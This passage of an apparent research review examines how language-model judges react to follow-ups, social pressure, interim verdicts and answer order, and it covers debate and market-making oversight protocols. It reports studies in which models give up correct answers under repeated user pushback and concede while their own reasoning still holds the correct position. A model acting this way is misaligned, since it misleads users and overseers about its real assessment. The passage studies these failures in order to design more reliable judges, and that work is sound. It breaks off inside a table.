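Splitting information across turns can cause errors even when nobody disagrees. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) divided 600 instructions for six tasks, including programming and arithmetic, into small pieces. Fifteen models received either the original instruction, all the pieces in one list, or one piece per turn from a simulated user. In one problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, but two melt every 15 minutes. A model told about the melting last may already have answered "three hours" and must then change its answer to five.

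Average performance fell by 39 per cent when models received the pieces of an instruction one at a time. When they received all the pieces in one list, they kept 95.1 per cent of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the loss. Models tended to answer too early and then rely on what they had said. In a smaller test, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had the same problem even when the instruction was spread over only two turns, the length of a question and one follow-up.

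Repeating the information later in the same conversation helped only partly. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 90.9 with the single list and 59.1 with separate turns. When the user restated all the pieces in a final message, its score rose to 76.6. That message contained everything in the list, so the remaining loss of about 14 points presumably came from the earlier turns, which the model could still see.

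The effect on a judge might be smaller. Laban and Hayashi studied tasks in which the model writes something new from incomplete instructions, and they expect less confusion in tasks such as classification. They also found no loss in a translation task, where the model could translate each new piece without changing its earlier translations. Choosing between two complete answers is closer to classification, but a new argument, unlike a new sentence to translate, can overturn everything the judge has written so far.

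The effect of the speaker is easier to isolate. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, asked six small open models a question, showed them a block of text and asked again. When the block repeated a wrong answer six times without attribution, the models abandoned 66.5 per cent of their correct answers, compared with 10.3 per cent when they were simply asked to double-check. Attributing the same six statements to numbered people lowered the figure to 57.4 per cent, and attributing them to a panel of expert professors raised it to 79.4 per cent.

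Most of the effect therefore did not depend on a speaker, at least in models of this size. Some of it is not sycophancy in the usual sense, because there was no user for the model to agree with. A designer who removes the user's name but leaves an answer repeated several times has probably not removed much of the pressure.

Kumaran and colleagues tested the remaining factor, the judge's attachment to its own answer, by showing or hiding that answer when they gave the judge advice. Their main model, Gemma 3 12B, changed its answer 13.1 per cent of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5 per cent when it could not. When the advice opposed its first answer, the rates were 39.2 and 85.0 per cent respectively. Seeing the first answer also raised the model's confidence in that answer by about 21 percentage points, although it added no new information.

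Gemma did more than copy the answer it was shown. In a task where it had to say which of two numbers was even, the researchers sometimes replaced its correct first answer with the wrong one. Gemma rejected the planted answer 74.5 per cent of the time, but changed its real first answer only 8.8 per cent of the time. Authorship also seems to matter, because when the prompt credited the visible answer to another model, Gemma changed its answer 33.2 per cent of the time, about as often as when the answer was hidden.

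This attachment makes a judge less willing to adopt a follow-up, so it cannot explain why seven of Kim and Khashabi's eight models adopted follow-ups more often. Some combination of the extra turn, the user and the wording must have outweighed it. The attachment may have been stronger in GPT-4o mini, but nobody has tested this directly.

Hiding the first answer removes the model's attachment to it, but reveals that the model gives opposing advice too much weight. Kumaran and colleagues compared Gemma's confidence after receiving advice with what Bayes' rule requires, given its initial confidence and the stated accuracy of the advice. With the answer hidden, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence about 2.6 times as far as it should have, while supporting advice moved it 1.1 times as far. On a question with two options, advice that is right 50 per cent of the time carries no information,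 yet when such advice opposed its hidden answer, Gemma switched more often than not unless its initial confidence was above roughly 77 per cent.

The two errors partly cancel out. After opposing advice, the model's confidence in its first answer was on average 30 points too low when that answer was hidden and 9 points too high when it was visible. Deleting the judge's answer and keeping the objection is therefore a poor remedy, because the judge then reads only one side. The claim that the objection disputes needs to stay too, along with the reasons for it, but with no indication of who made it.

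### Newer models

In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) make the closest comparison on newer models. They asked five models questions about images, such as clocks and medical slides, and for each model kept only the questions it answered correctly. A user then asserted a wrong answer in one of five styles. The assertion came either in the same prompt as the question or in a second turn, after the model had answered, with the model's reasoning and answer still visible.

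| Model | Adopted the wrong answer, single prompt | Adopted it, second turn |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 43.4% | 44.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.0% | 23.6% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 59.6% | 54.5% |
| Grok 4.2 | 36.9% | 10.8% |

Here too, the direction of the effect depends on the model. Having answered first made Claude Sonnet 4.6 more likely to give way to the user's wrong answer and Grok 4.2 much less likely. Both results would fit the earlier evidence if Grok was influenced mainly by attachment to its first answer and Claude mainly by pressure from the conversation, but the experiment changed both factors at once and so cannot separate them. Another important difference from Kim and Khashabi's experiment is that the single prompt contained only the user's wrong answer, without a competing correct one. Because Islam and colleagues kept only questions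 that the models had answered correctly, their figures cannot show whether a second turn produces more corrections as well as mistakes.

### Repeated disagreement

A follow-up gives the challenger another chance to persuade the judge. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) tested follow-ups on judges that had already given a verdict. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini compared 100 pairs of answers written by other models, so their only stake was in their own verdicts. Repeating the question changed 1 per cent of the verdicts, and a neutral request to reconsider changed none. A challenge that argued for the rejected answer changed 49 per cent, and one that cited disagreeing experts changed 74 per cent.

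Human preferences were available for most of the pairs. The judges reversed 54 per cent of the verdicts that disagreed with people and 45 per cent of those that agreed, so the correction rate was positive. But 68 per cent of the verdicts had agreed with people to begin with, so by the accuracy formula, agreement falls to about 55 per cent. The judges' stated confidence did not help identify which verdicts were likely to be reversed, because it was always between 70 and 100 per cent.

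The figure of 49 per cent is best treated as a worst case. In a second test, Dutta and Moharir chose which answer to argue for without regard to the verdict. Only 19.4 per cent of verdicts changed, and on balance the judges did not move towards the answer being argued for. This is hard to reconcile with the first test. If about half of these challenges opposed the verdict and succeeded as often as before, roughly a quarter of all verdicts should have changed, all of them towards that answer.

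Several challenges in a row can also move a verdict back and forth, so the recorded result can depend on when the conversation stops. When the researchers expressed doubt, then cited experts, then gave reasons, the share of verdicts that differed from the original was 10.2 per cent after the first challenge, 39.0 per cent after the second and 18.6 per cent after the third.

Recent models can still give in to sustained pressure. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a model play a mistaken user who argued for up to 25 turns and adapted each message to the previous reply. The table shows how often four commercial models had endorsed the user's false factual assumption by a given turn. Between 2 and 8 per cent of the conversations count as failures from the start, because the model did not state the correct position in its first reply.

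| Model | Within 5 turns | Within 10 turns | Within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 45% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 62% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 76% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 93% | 97% |

Tang and colleagues ended a conversation as soon as the model gave way, so these figures can only rise with time, and the rise doesn't show that resistance wears down. In conversations where GPT-5.6 Terra held out for the first ten turns, the risk of it giving way in each later block of five turns was about 11 to 17 per cent, compared with 27 per cent in turns six to ten. Even so, a modest risk per turn adds up, so a challenger who may continue indefinitely will often win.

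The researchers could read the reasoning of some models. In 50 to 89 per cent of the analysed turns where these models gave way, their reasoning still contained the correct position. The models often seem to concede without being convinced, so a judge's changed verdict may not reflect its own assessment of the evidence.

The kind of pressure matters as well as its length. Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, compared two kinds of five-turn conversation with 13 assistants. The median rate of mirroring the user's side was 50 per cent when the user pressed for the assistant's opinion, and 79 per cent when the user argued a case without asking for an opinion. Many of their topics were political or philosophical questions with no agreed answer, so mirroring the user was not necessarily an error.

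A test with only one kind of challenge can also rank judges wrongly. *Resistant to Lawyers, Defeated by Disagreement* tested models on 180 questions, mainly about US law, and found that they abandoned a correct answer in 62.1 per cent of challenges. The model that best resisted claims of a lawyer's authority still gave way on 70.7 per cent of items when the user simply disagreed. Appeals to authority were the most effective challenge to Dutta and Moharir's judges.

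### Judging in a fresh context

As a practical remedy, Kim and Khashabi recommend presenting the disagreement as an evaluation task in a new session. Laban and Hayashi similarly advise users to gather everything into one message and start a new conversation.

Suppose the judge in the Rome dispute has answered "Rome" and a user has objected that New York gets more snow. The designer opens a new context with the question, the latitude argument and the snow argument. The designer replaces "your answer" and "the user" with neutral labels and leaves out the earlier verdict. Both claims should have the same form, so "You're wrong, it should be New York" becomes a statement that New York lies farther north, followed by the reason. If the user repeated the objection five times, it appears once. The judge then reasons about both claims before giving a verdict, and neither party can reply afterwards.

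A judge given a fresh context can still benefit from an earlier exchange. If the Rome speaker has explained why snow is a poor guide to latitude, the new input can include that reply alongside the argument it answers.

The expected gain in accuracy from using a fresh context is modest when the judge's first answer is right half the time, as the average of 1.7 points suggests. The gain is larger for a judge that accepts almost any rebuttal, such as Llama-3.3-70B, and probably for one whose first answers are usually right. The stronger reason to use a fresh context may be that each side presents its case only once, so neither can gain by persisting.

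Removing authorship also removes information. An adviser who is right 90 per cent of the time deserves more weight than one who is right 60 per cent of the time, and a user may know things about their own situation that no other source can confirm. A designer can add a verified record of accuracy to the input, but should not let the speakers describe their own credentials. The judge must still use the record properly, which Gemma did not do.

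The new judge also lacks what the old one gathered, such as documents it read or calculations it ran. The designer must copy the relevant material, which takes time and computing, and whoever selects or rewrites it can bias the case toward one side. The new judge cannot ask either party what they meant unless the protocol adds another round of questions. A fresh context also does not make the same model an independent reviewer, since it may repeat the error that led to its first answer. In the side-by-side version of Kim and Khashabi's experiment, models still failed to correct about 44 per cent of their wrong answers.

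When the conversation has to continue, Dutta and Moharir suggest requiring the judge to identify a substantive error in its evaluation before changing its verdict. Unlike a complete ban on follow-ups, this would still allow errors to be corrected. They have not tested this requirement, and their results give some reason for caution. When their judges changed a verdict, the new explanation usually had little in common with the old one, so a judge might invent an error to justify a concession it was going to make anyway.

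## Asking for a verdict after every argument or only at the end

A judge working in a fresh context reads everything and answers once. Other protocols ask for a verdict after each argument, usually as a probability. Interim verdicts give the designer information that a single final answer can't, but a judge who has stated a view may then be reluctant to change it.

### What interim verdicts are for

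*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested debates in which the judge gave a new verdict on every turn. Nineteen people, most of them experienced debaters, argued and judged questions about science fiction stories that the judge of each debate had not read. The judge first gave a probability for each of two answers. Both debaters then wrote opening statements without seeing each other's, and after that the judge, debater A and debater B took turns. On each of the judge's turns, the judge could ask questions or say which points still needed support, and gave new probabilities that the debaters could see, so each side could aim its next speech at the judge's remaining doubts.

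The judge also decided when to stop, under this scoring rule:

score = log₂(final probability of the correct answer) − 0.05 × number of times the judge continued

The logarithm rewards judges for reporting what they believe, and the penalty discourages them from asking for rounds that would teach them little. Suppose a judge at 80 per cent thinks another round has a two in three chance of raising that to 90 and a one in three chance of lowering it to 60. The expected score before the penalty rises from −0.72 to −0.64, which is more than the 0.05 penalty for another round, so the judge should continue. A judge at 95 per cent who expects to move only to 98 or 90 would gain about 0.02 and should stop. The human debates lasted 2.7 rounds on average and the judges were right 84 per cent of the time, compared with 4.0 rounds and 74 per cent for consultancy.

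Interim verdicts can also show which argument moved the judge, though percentage points measure this poorly. In the Rome dispute, the latitudes multiply a Bayesian judge's odds by six in either order, but add 36 percentage points if they come first and 42 if they come second.

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, avoid the problem by measuring changes in odds. They use decibans (ten times the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which the odds change), so the latitudes are worth 7.8 decibans in either position. They gave models up to 16 experimental results that bore on a biological hypothesis and recorded the models' probability at each stage. In the questions about drugs, this revealed two errors that a final probability would not have shown. By the standard of an expert ranking, all the models gave too little weight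 to results for other drugs that work by the same mechanism, and all but the researchers' own trained model gave too much weight to broad summaries that bore only indirectly on the hypothesis.

### Stopping too soon and holding on

Judges who can stop a debate sometimes do so too soon. Michael and colleagues found that in 25 per cent of the wrong verdicts on human debates, the judge had stopped after one round, before either debater could answer the other. In another 8 per cent, the judge had stopped immediately after changing sides, so nobody could respond to the new reasoning. There were only about two dozen wrong verdicts, so these were about six debates and two debates respectively. The researchers classified only the wrong verdicts, and early stopping may have been just as common among the right ones. Still, it would take little effort to adopt their suggestion of requiring one extra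 round after the opening round and after any change of side.

A judge's high stated confidence is a weak reason to stop a debate. Judges who were at least 95 per cent sure in these debates were right 88 per cent of the time. In Carro and colleagues' 2026 study of human and model judges, people who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 after a debate were right 75 per cent of the time.

Asking for a verdict can also change later verdicts. In Wojciechowski and colleagues' study, giving interim ratings made Polish participants respond more to the next piece of evidence. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, Gemma tended to keep its earlier answer when it could see it. Michael and colleagues had no comparison group that gave probabilities only at the end, so their results don't show whether asking for them earlier helped or hurt.

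Other experiments suggest that models tend to keep their answers consistent with those they have just given. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), people and models gave several probabilities, including a final one, for a scenario about a doctor and a nurse. One model reported complete certainty all 210 times when it had to assess the strength of the evidence before giving its final probability, but a median of 95 per cent when it made that assessment afterwards. GPT-4o showed a large effect of the same kind, and people a smaller one. The first model's certainty came largely from its extreme assessments of the evidence, so an early exaggeration seems to have carried over into the final figure. In *Ask WhAI* (2025), a model playing a doctor shifted from caution towards belief when it had to name a diagnosis before explaining how far it believed in it.

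Cekinmez and colleagues tested whether the timing of the question affects language models as it affects people. The belief-adjustment model links step-by-step answers in people with recency, but many of the models diverged from this pattern, and the paper's title calls the two sets of biases opposite. The position effects were also stronger in newer models than in their predecessors. Designers therefore can't rely on human results to decide when to question a model judge, or count on a newer model to remove the position effects.

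More encouragingly, *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that larger and more capable pre-trained models assign probabilities that fit Bayes' theorem better. Both findings can be true, since a model may combine a new fact with its prior belief fairly well and still give that fact a different weight in a different position. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) shows this kind of order dependence in a numerical task, where a language model estimated an unknown function from a growing set of observations. The model's final estimate could change with the order of the observations, whereas a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method, reaches the same estimate in any order.

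With a model judge, the designer can get interim verdicts without influencing the final one. After each argument, the designer copies the conversation, asks the copy for a probability and discards the copy, while the original judge continues without having answered. The copies' answers can show when to stop and which arguments mattered. With human judges, the designer can ask different people at different points, but this requires more judges. In both cases, the designer must also decide whether to show debaters the interim verdicts, because a debater who knows what the judge doubts can use that knowledge to explain or to mislead.

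### Verdicts before and after a debate

Carro and colleagues asked each judge for only two verdicts, one before the arguments and one after. The questions concerned ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and the imaging of black holes, and Claude Opus 4.5 argued the cases. Comparing the two verdicts shows how many people changed a wrong answer and how many changed a right one.

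| Human judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 38 of 92 (41%) | 41 of 80 (51%) |
| Right after | 53 of 92 (58%) | 39 of 80 (49%) |
| Wrong answers changed to right | 19 of 54 (35%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Right answers changed to wrong | 4 of 38 (11%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

Judges were more than three times as likely to abandon a wrong answer as a right one after a debate, but about equally likely to abandon either after a consultancy. The final verdicts alone would have been much less informative, since judges gave 53 right answers out of 92, which they could have done by guessing.

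The AI judges mostly started with better answers and gained less. GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 per cent after the debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 per cent, which could be due to chance, and the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72 to 48 per cent. The other three commercial models changed by about three points or less.

In a second version, the researchers told the AI judges what to believe about the general topic. Claude Sonnet 4 then moved further towards the assigned belief whether or not it was true. Its accuracy rose from 91 to 93 per cent under true beliefs and fell from 13 to 8 per cent under false ones. This looks like a judge defending its position, but the model may only have been following its instructions, which also told it to answer from the assigned perspective. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy under false beliefs rose from 4 to 20 per cent.

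None of this shows how the first verdict affected the second, because every judge gave an opinion before the debate. The nearest thing to a control is a group of 89 people who answered one question before the debate and a different one, on the same general topic, after it. They were right 58 per cent of the time, as often as the judges who answered the same question twice. But the debate was less relevant to their final question, which could hide any harm from answering the same question twice.

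### Market making

In Evan Hubinger's 2020 proposal, *AI safety via market making*, a model predicts the human judge's final answer to a question after every argument, instead of the judge being asked each time. The model, M, makes its first prediction before it sees any arguments. An adversary model, Adv, then writes an argument meant to move the human as far as possible from that prediction. M reads the argument and predicts again, and the two continue until the prediction settles or they reach a fixed number of rounds. *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) explains that the human reads all the arguments and answers only after this exchange ends. Training rewards M for predicting that answer at every step, and Adv for the size of each shift it causes.

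M's prediction works like the price in a betting market, and Adv is like a trader who can release information. The trader can profit from any argument that would move the price, so once the price stops moving, it should already reflect every argument Adv could offer. After training, the designer discards Adv and uses M alone. In the Rome dispute, a well-trained M that took both arguments into account would predict 75 per cent at the start.

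The scheme works only if Adv maximises only its next shift in M's prediction. Suppose M has not yet learned to anticipate the arguments, and Adv can present both the latitudes and the snow. Presenting them together moves the prediction from 50 to 75 per cent, a shift of 25 points. Presenting the latitudes and then the snow moves it up and partly back, for a total of about 46 points. Presenting the snow first gives about 58 points, because the snow is misleading and leaves more for the latitudes to correct. An adversary that maximises its total reward would therefore present the two separately and might mislead the judge first. One that considers only the next step would start with the latitudes, which cause the largest immediate shift. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025), which describes market making for groups of language models, also presents this short-sightedness as a main advantage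 of the method.

M's prediction can settle and still be wrong, because M will learn to predict a false answer if the human finds a false argument for it more convincing than the true reply. Debate has the same risk. Hubinger accepts it but hopes to reduce it by letting Adv question earlier copies of itself and expose their lies.

Market making may also require the judge to read more than a debate does. One commenter on the proposal gives the example of a judge who can add only two numbers at a time and wants the total of a long list. In a debate, the speakers can narrow their dispute to a single sum, whereas market making has to show the judge the whole addition. Adv could shorten it by citing M's predictions for the two halves of the list, but the judge would then have to trust figures it can't check.

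### Comparing earlier beliefs with later ones

A judge who stops early, or a designer who traces which argument mattered, relies on interim probabilities being sound forecasts. One test of this needs no answer key. A coherent judge's current probability equals the average of the probabilities it may hold later, each weighted by its chance:

current probability = sum of (chance of each later probability × that probability)

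Suppose a judge is 60 per cent confident that the answer is Rome, and thinks the next argument is equally likely to raise that to 90 or lower it to 30. The average of those is 60, the same as the judge's current confidence, as it should be. A judge who expected to end at 75 on average should say 75 now. Mathematicians call a sequence a martingale if its expected next value, given what is known so far, always equals its current value.

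If judges who report 60 per cent end at 75 per cent on average, their earlier reports were too low as predictions of their later ones. Someone could profit by buying bets on Rome at prices matching the earlier reports and selling them at prices matching the later ones. The test doesn't show which report was wrong, since the judges may have neglected evidence they already had, or the later arguments may have swayed them too far.

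Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measure a related fault, incoherence in a model's probabilities for connected events. Their measure is the largest profit that someone could guarantee by betting against those probabilities. They found that the incoherence was substantial and that irrelevant details could increase it tenfold.

The averaging test applies to the judge's probability for a fixed claim, such as "Rome lies farther north", not to its confidence in whichever answer it prefers. The judge in the example ends at either 90 per cent for Rome or 70 per cent for New York (30 per cent for Rome). Its belief about Rome therefore averages 60 per cent, while its confidence in its preferred answer averages 80. In Carro and colleagues' consultancies, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100 without any gain in accuracy, which is worrying but doesn't by itself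 violate the averaging rule.

The sample must also include disputes in which the claim is false. If the judge's probabilities are accurate, Rome is right in 90 per cent of the disputes that end at 90 and in 30 per cent of those that end at 30. So among the disputes where Rome is right, three quarters end at 90 and one quarter at 30, and the average final probability is 75. A coherent judge would appear to fail if the designer looked only at the disputes where Rome is right.

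The later arguments must also arrive in the way the judge expects. If a challenger always attacks the judge's first answer and the judge doesn't know this, even a coherent judge's probabilities may drift in one direction. The average also varies by chance. When later probabilities are 90% or 30%, its standard error is 3 percentage points over 100 independent disputes and nearly 7 over 20.

A judge that always says 50 per cent passes the test but is useless. A judge can also overreact at one step and still pass the test there. For example, if the evidence justifies 70 or 50 per cent with equal probability but the judge reports 90 or 30, the average is still 60. The error shows up only when the 90s later drift back towards 70, or when the designer compares the reports with the correct answers.

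### Language models under the test

Falck and colleagues used the martingale property in 2024 to argue that language models don't learn from examples in their prompts as a Bayesian would. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned it into a measure of how models reason, using a simple regression:

change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × earlier belief + error

β₁ is called the Martingale Score, and for a Bayesian it should be zero. A positive score means that higher beliefs tend to rise more, or fall less, than lower ones, a pattern called entrenchment. With a score of 0.1, two beliefs that start 50 points apart end up 55 points apart on average.

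Six models, all well behind the best current models, reasoned about forecasting questions, contested opinions and whether a conference should accept a paper. A separate model read each step and estimated the belief it expressed, so nobody had to interrupt the reasoning to ask for a verdict. The score was positive in 51 of the 54 set-ups in which a model reasoned alone. It averaged 0.04 for forecasts and 0.10 for opinions. Random errors in the estimates of the earlier belief would lower the score, so they can't explain why it was positive. In forecasting, set-ups with scores further from zero tended to produce less accurate predictions.

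When two copies of a model debated each other, none of the 18 set-ups in forecasting had a score reliably different from zero, but 11 of the 18 on conference papers showed significant entrenchment. Having an opponent therefore does not guarantee that beliefs will respond properly to the arguments.

The Martingale Score leaves out β₀, so a designer should check β₀ as well. If every judge's belief rose by 15 points regardless of its starting level, β₁ would be zero, but the judges would still fail the averaging test.

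He and colleagues mainly studied how beliefs change as a model reasons without new outside evidence. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) likewise applies the martingale property to a model's own successive answers. Igoe and colleagues studied new evidence, and they could compare each change in belief with the correct answer. All their models overreacted. Qwen3 without written reasoning was the worst, with updates about eight times too large on the deciban scale. When evidence moved that model from 50 to 91 per cent, the outcomes justified a move to only about 57 per cent. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol overreacted less severely.

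Models can also update too little. Yuan and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* that models treat new information as retrieved background rather than as evidence that should shift a probability. A designer therefore has to measure how much a judge updates on the task at hand.

Training can improve a judge's updates. Igoe and colleagues rewarded one version of Qwen3 for giving probabilities close to the correct answers, and its updates became nearly the right size, with 89 per cent of each change justified on average. They trained another version as a classifier. It gave the most accurate probabilities overall, but only 41 per cent of each change was justified. A judge chosen for its accuracy may therefore still be a poor guide to when a debate should stop or which argument should have changed its probabilities.

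## Position bias when both claims are shown together, and how to correct it

When a judge reads both claims in one input and answers once, there is no earlier verdict for it to stick to and no user for it to agree with. But it still reads one claim first, and many judges give a different verdict when the order is swapped.

### Why a claim's place matters

Position bias arises partly because a language model processes its input in layers, and in each layer a token can draw information only from itself and the tokens before it. Suppose an input has three tokens, and in each layer every token takes an equal average of the content available to it. After one layer, a third of the last token's content comes from each of the three. After two layers, 61 per cent comes from the first token, 28 per cent from the second and 11 per cent from the third, because the second and third tokens already contained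 some of the first token's content after the first layer.

*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) works out the same effect for a long input. If x is a place in the input, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, its influence on the final token after H layers is

influence = (ln 1/x)^(H − 1) / (H − 1)!

By this formula, the first tenth of the input has 10 per cent of the total influence after one layer, 33 per cent after two and 60 per cent after three. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) points out that text after the opening words still matters in large modern models, although the formula predicts that it would have almost no influence after dozens of layers. The formula leaves out residual connections, which carry each token's own content forward from layer to layer and so help later text keep its influence.

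Many models also mark each token's position with an encoding that weakens the connection between distant tokens. Since the model writes its verdict at the end of the input, these encodings favour the second claim. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) finds that the encodings only partly offset the advantage of early text, which loses influence within each layer but regains it over successive layers.

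Training also affects position bias. In *Lost in the Middle*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) trained small language models from scratch on lists of 64 nouns. Models that had to recall the whole list in any order tended to start from the beginning. Models that had to recall only the last few words did best near the end, and GPT-2 models that learned both tasks did best at both ends. T5, which can read its input in both directions, learned to recall the whole list without favouring the beginning. A preference for late text can therefore come directly from the training task, while a preference for early text seems to also require a model that reads in only one direction.

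These studies measured influence and recall, not verdicts. A judge that recalls the first claim better might also find more faults in it, so we can only learn the direction of the bias by testing judges.

### How often swapping changes the verdict

In a swap test, the judge sees the same two claims in both orders. Its verdict is stable if it picks the same claim both times, and it has flipped if it picks the same position both times, whether first or second.

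In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models judge 1,200 pairs of news summaries in both orders. They kept the summaries close to a fixed length, because the judges otherwise favoured the longer one in 74 per cent of decided comparisons. When the judges had to choose a winner, swapping the order changed the verdict on 24 per cent of pairs for the most consistent judge (GPT-OSS-120b) and 53 per cent for the least consistent (DeepSeek-V3.1).

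The direction of the bias depended on whether the prompt placed the news article before or after the summaries. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge more often favoured the summary next to the article. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, favoured the second summary when the article came last and overwhelmingly favoured the first when the article came first. It may be easier for a model to check a summary against nearby text. Moving a source document within the prompt could therefore reverse a previously measured bias.

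In April, Lech Mazur (2026) announced a benchmark that shows judges two lightly edited versions of the same story. In the launch results, the median model flipped on 45 per cent of the pairs it decided, and GPT-5.4 flipped on 66 per cent. On average, models picked the story they saw first 63 per cent of the time and rated it 0.26 points higher on a scale from 1 to 7. Mistral Large 3 instead rated the second story higher. Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro had the lowest flip rate, 20 per cent, but decided only 55 per cent of the pairs.

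Other benchmarks give much smaller figures, partly because they measure something different. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on pairs in both orders and recorded how far the first answer's share of wins was from one half. The difference was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.192 for the small model Qwen 3 8B, for which one position won about 69 per cent of the time. Frontier and reasoning models still had some bias, but less than small, cheap ones.

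This net figure can be small even when many verdicts change with the order. If a judge picks whichever answer is shown first in both orders on 20 per cent of pairs, and whichever is shown second in both orders on another 20 per cent, its net bias is zero, but its verdict flips on 40 per cent of the pairs. A designer therefore needs both the net bias, which shows whether one position has an advantage, and the flip rate, which shows how many verdicts depend on the order.

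Some flips have nothing to do with position. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that two judges changed some verdicts when given identical input again, even with settings meant to remove randomness. A swap test should therefore include repeats in the same order, and count only the changes beyond those seen in the repeats as evidence of position bias.

### Why close claims flip more often

Shi, Ma and colleagues collected more than 150,000 judgments from 15 models for *Judging the Judges*. They found that position bias depended strongly on the difference in quality between the two answers and only weakly on their length.

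Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino, in *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering*, varied how clear the right choice was. In one task, five models answered questions in Italian, given a passage that contained the answer. In another, they chose between two answers that people had rated differently. In a third, without seeing the original forum post, they chose between two similar replies to it, one of which had changed the poster's mind. Each cell in the table gives the models' accuracy when the better option came first, then when it came second.

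| Model | Passage supplied | Answers rated by people | Persuasive replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.0% / 84.6% | 83.7% / 37.2% | 41.1% / 75.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 91.8% / 90.7% | 73.6% / 56.3% | 30.2% / 82.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 93.0% / 90.9% | 79.1% / 49.0% | 32.1% / 80.8% |
| Gemini 2 | 93.0% / 91.3% | 64.9% / 69.6% | 47.0% / 76.6% |
| Phi-4-14B | 92.3% / 91.2% | 78.8% / 50.5% | 17.8% / 82.0% |

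When given the passage, four of the five models were almost equally accurate in both orders. On the persuasive replies, all five were much more accurate when the better reply came second. Gemma's accuracy rose by 52 percentage points, so the order must have changed its verdict on at least 52 per cent of the pairs. Averaged over both orders, it was right only 56 per cent of the time.

Labruna and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned from online discussions that a stronger argument often follows a weaker one to rebut it. If so, a debate judge could favour the second speaker even when the speakers wrote simultaneously. When comparing answers rated by people, the same models mostly favoured the first option, so a designer can't assume that a bias found on one kind of text will hold for another.

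A clear difference in quality can make position irrelevant. When the two judges in *Pinned and Still Unstable* compared a stronger model with a much weaker one, the same model won overall in all ten reruns, whichever model came first.

The results from Zarei and colleagues show that similarity of text is a poor guide to which verdicts will flip. The pairs on which their judges flipped were hardly more alike in wording or structure than the pairs with stable verdicts. This need not conflict with the other evidence, because nearly all their summaries were close paraphrases of each other, and two texts can share most of their words and still differ in quality if one contains a serious error.

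### A simple model of position bias

A formula can show how a fixed preference for one position has a large effect on close pairs and a small effect on others:

log-odds of choosing the first claim = quality difference + position term

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so zero means an even chance, 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 for the first claim, and a negative number favours the second claim. The quality difference is positive when the first claim is better. Swapping the claims changes the sign of the quality difference but leaves the position term the same.

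Suppose the better claim has a log-odds advantage of 0.5, and the judge's position bias adds 1 to the log-odds of whichever claim it reads first. When the better claim comes first, its log-odds are 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, and it wins 82 per cent of the time. When it comes second, its log-odds are 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and it wins 38 per cent of the time. Averaging the two log-odds gives the true advantage of 0.5, which corresponds to a 62 per cent chance of winning.

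The next table keeps the position term at 1 and changes the difference in quality.

| Advantage of the better claim | Wins when first | Wins when second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (equal claims) | 73% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 82% | 38% |
| 2 | 95% | 73% |
| 4 | 99% | 95% |

The judge follows the same rule in every row, yet the effect of order shrinks from 46 percentage points to 4. Stronger order effects on close pairs therefore don't prove that a judge switches to a different strategy when it can't decide.

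Fitch (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, gave a version of Google's Gemma 4 two documents that recommended different options, such as two methods of managing a project. The model favoured the first document under all ten wordings tested. The position terms ranged from 0.17 to 0.88, which means that the first of two otherwise equal documents would win between 54 and 71 per cent of the time. The bias was strongest when the documents were identical except for the option they recommended.

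*BayesJudge* (2026) fits a position term to judges of news summaries. All three judges in one comparison favoured the second summary, with position terms of 0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and 2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5. If these are log-odds, Claude Haiku 4.5 would pick the second of two equally good summaries 91 per cent of the time.

The position term can also depend on the claims. *Fragile Preferences* tested three older models on choices between job candidates and between paint colours for a child's room. The models tended to favour the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor. Subtracting one average position term from every verdict would therefore correct some pairs and make others worse.

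Judging the same pair in both orders avoids this problem, because the position bias can differ between pairs as long as it stays the same when a pair is swapped. If the bias changes with the order, some error remains. Suppose the log-odds for the better claim would be 0.5 without position bias, but the judge favours the first claim by 1 when the better claim comes first and by only 0.4 when the worse one does. The average is then 0.8 instead of 0.5. The two judgments can't reveal this error, because any pair of log-odds fits the formula exactly.

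### The remedies and their costs

| Remedy | Readings per pair | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
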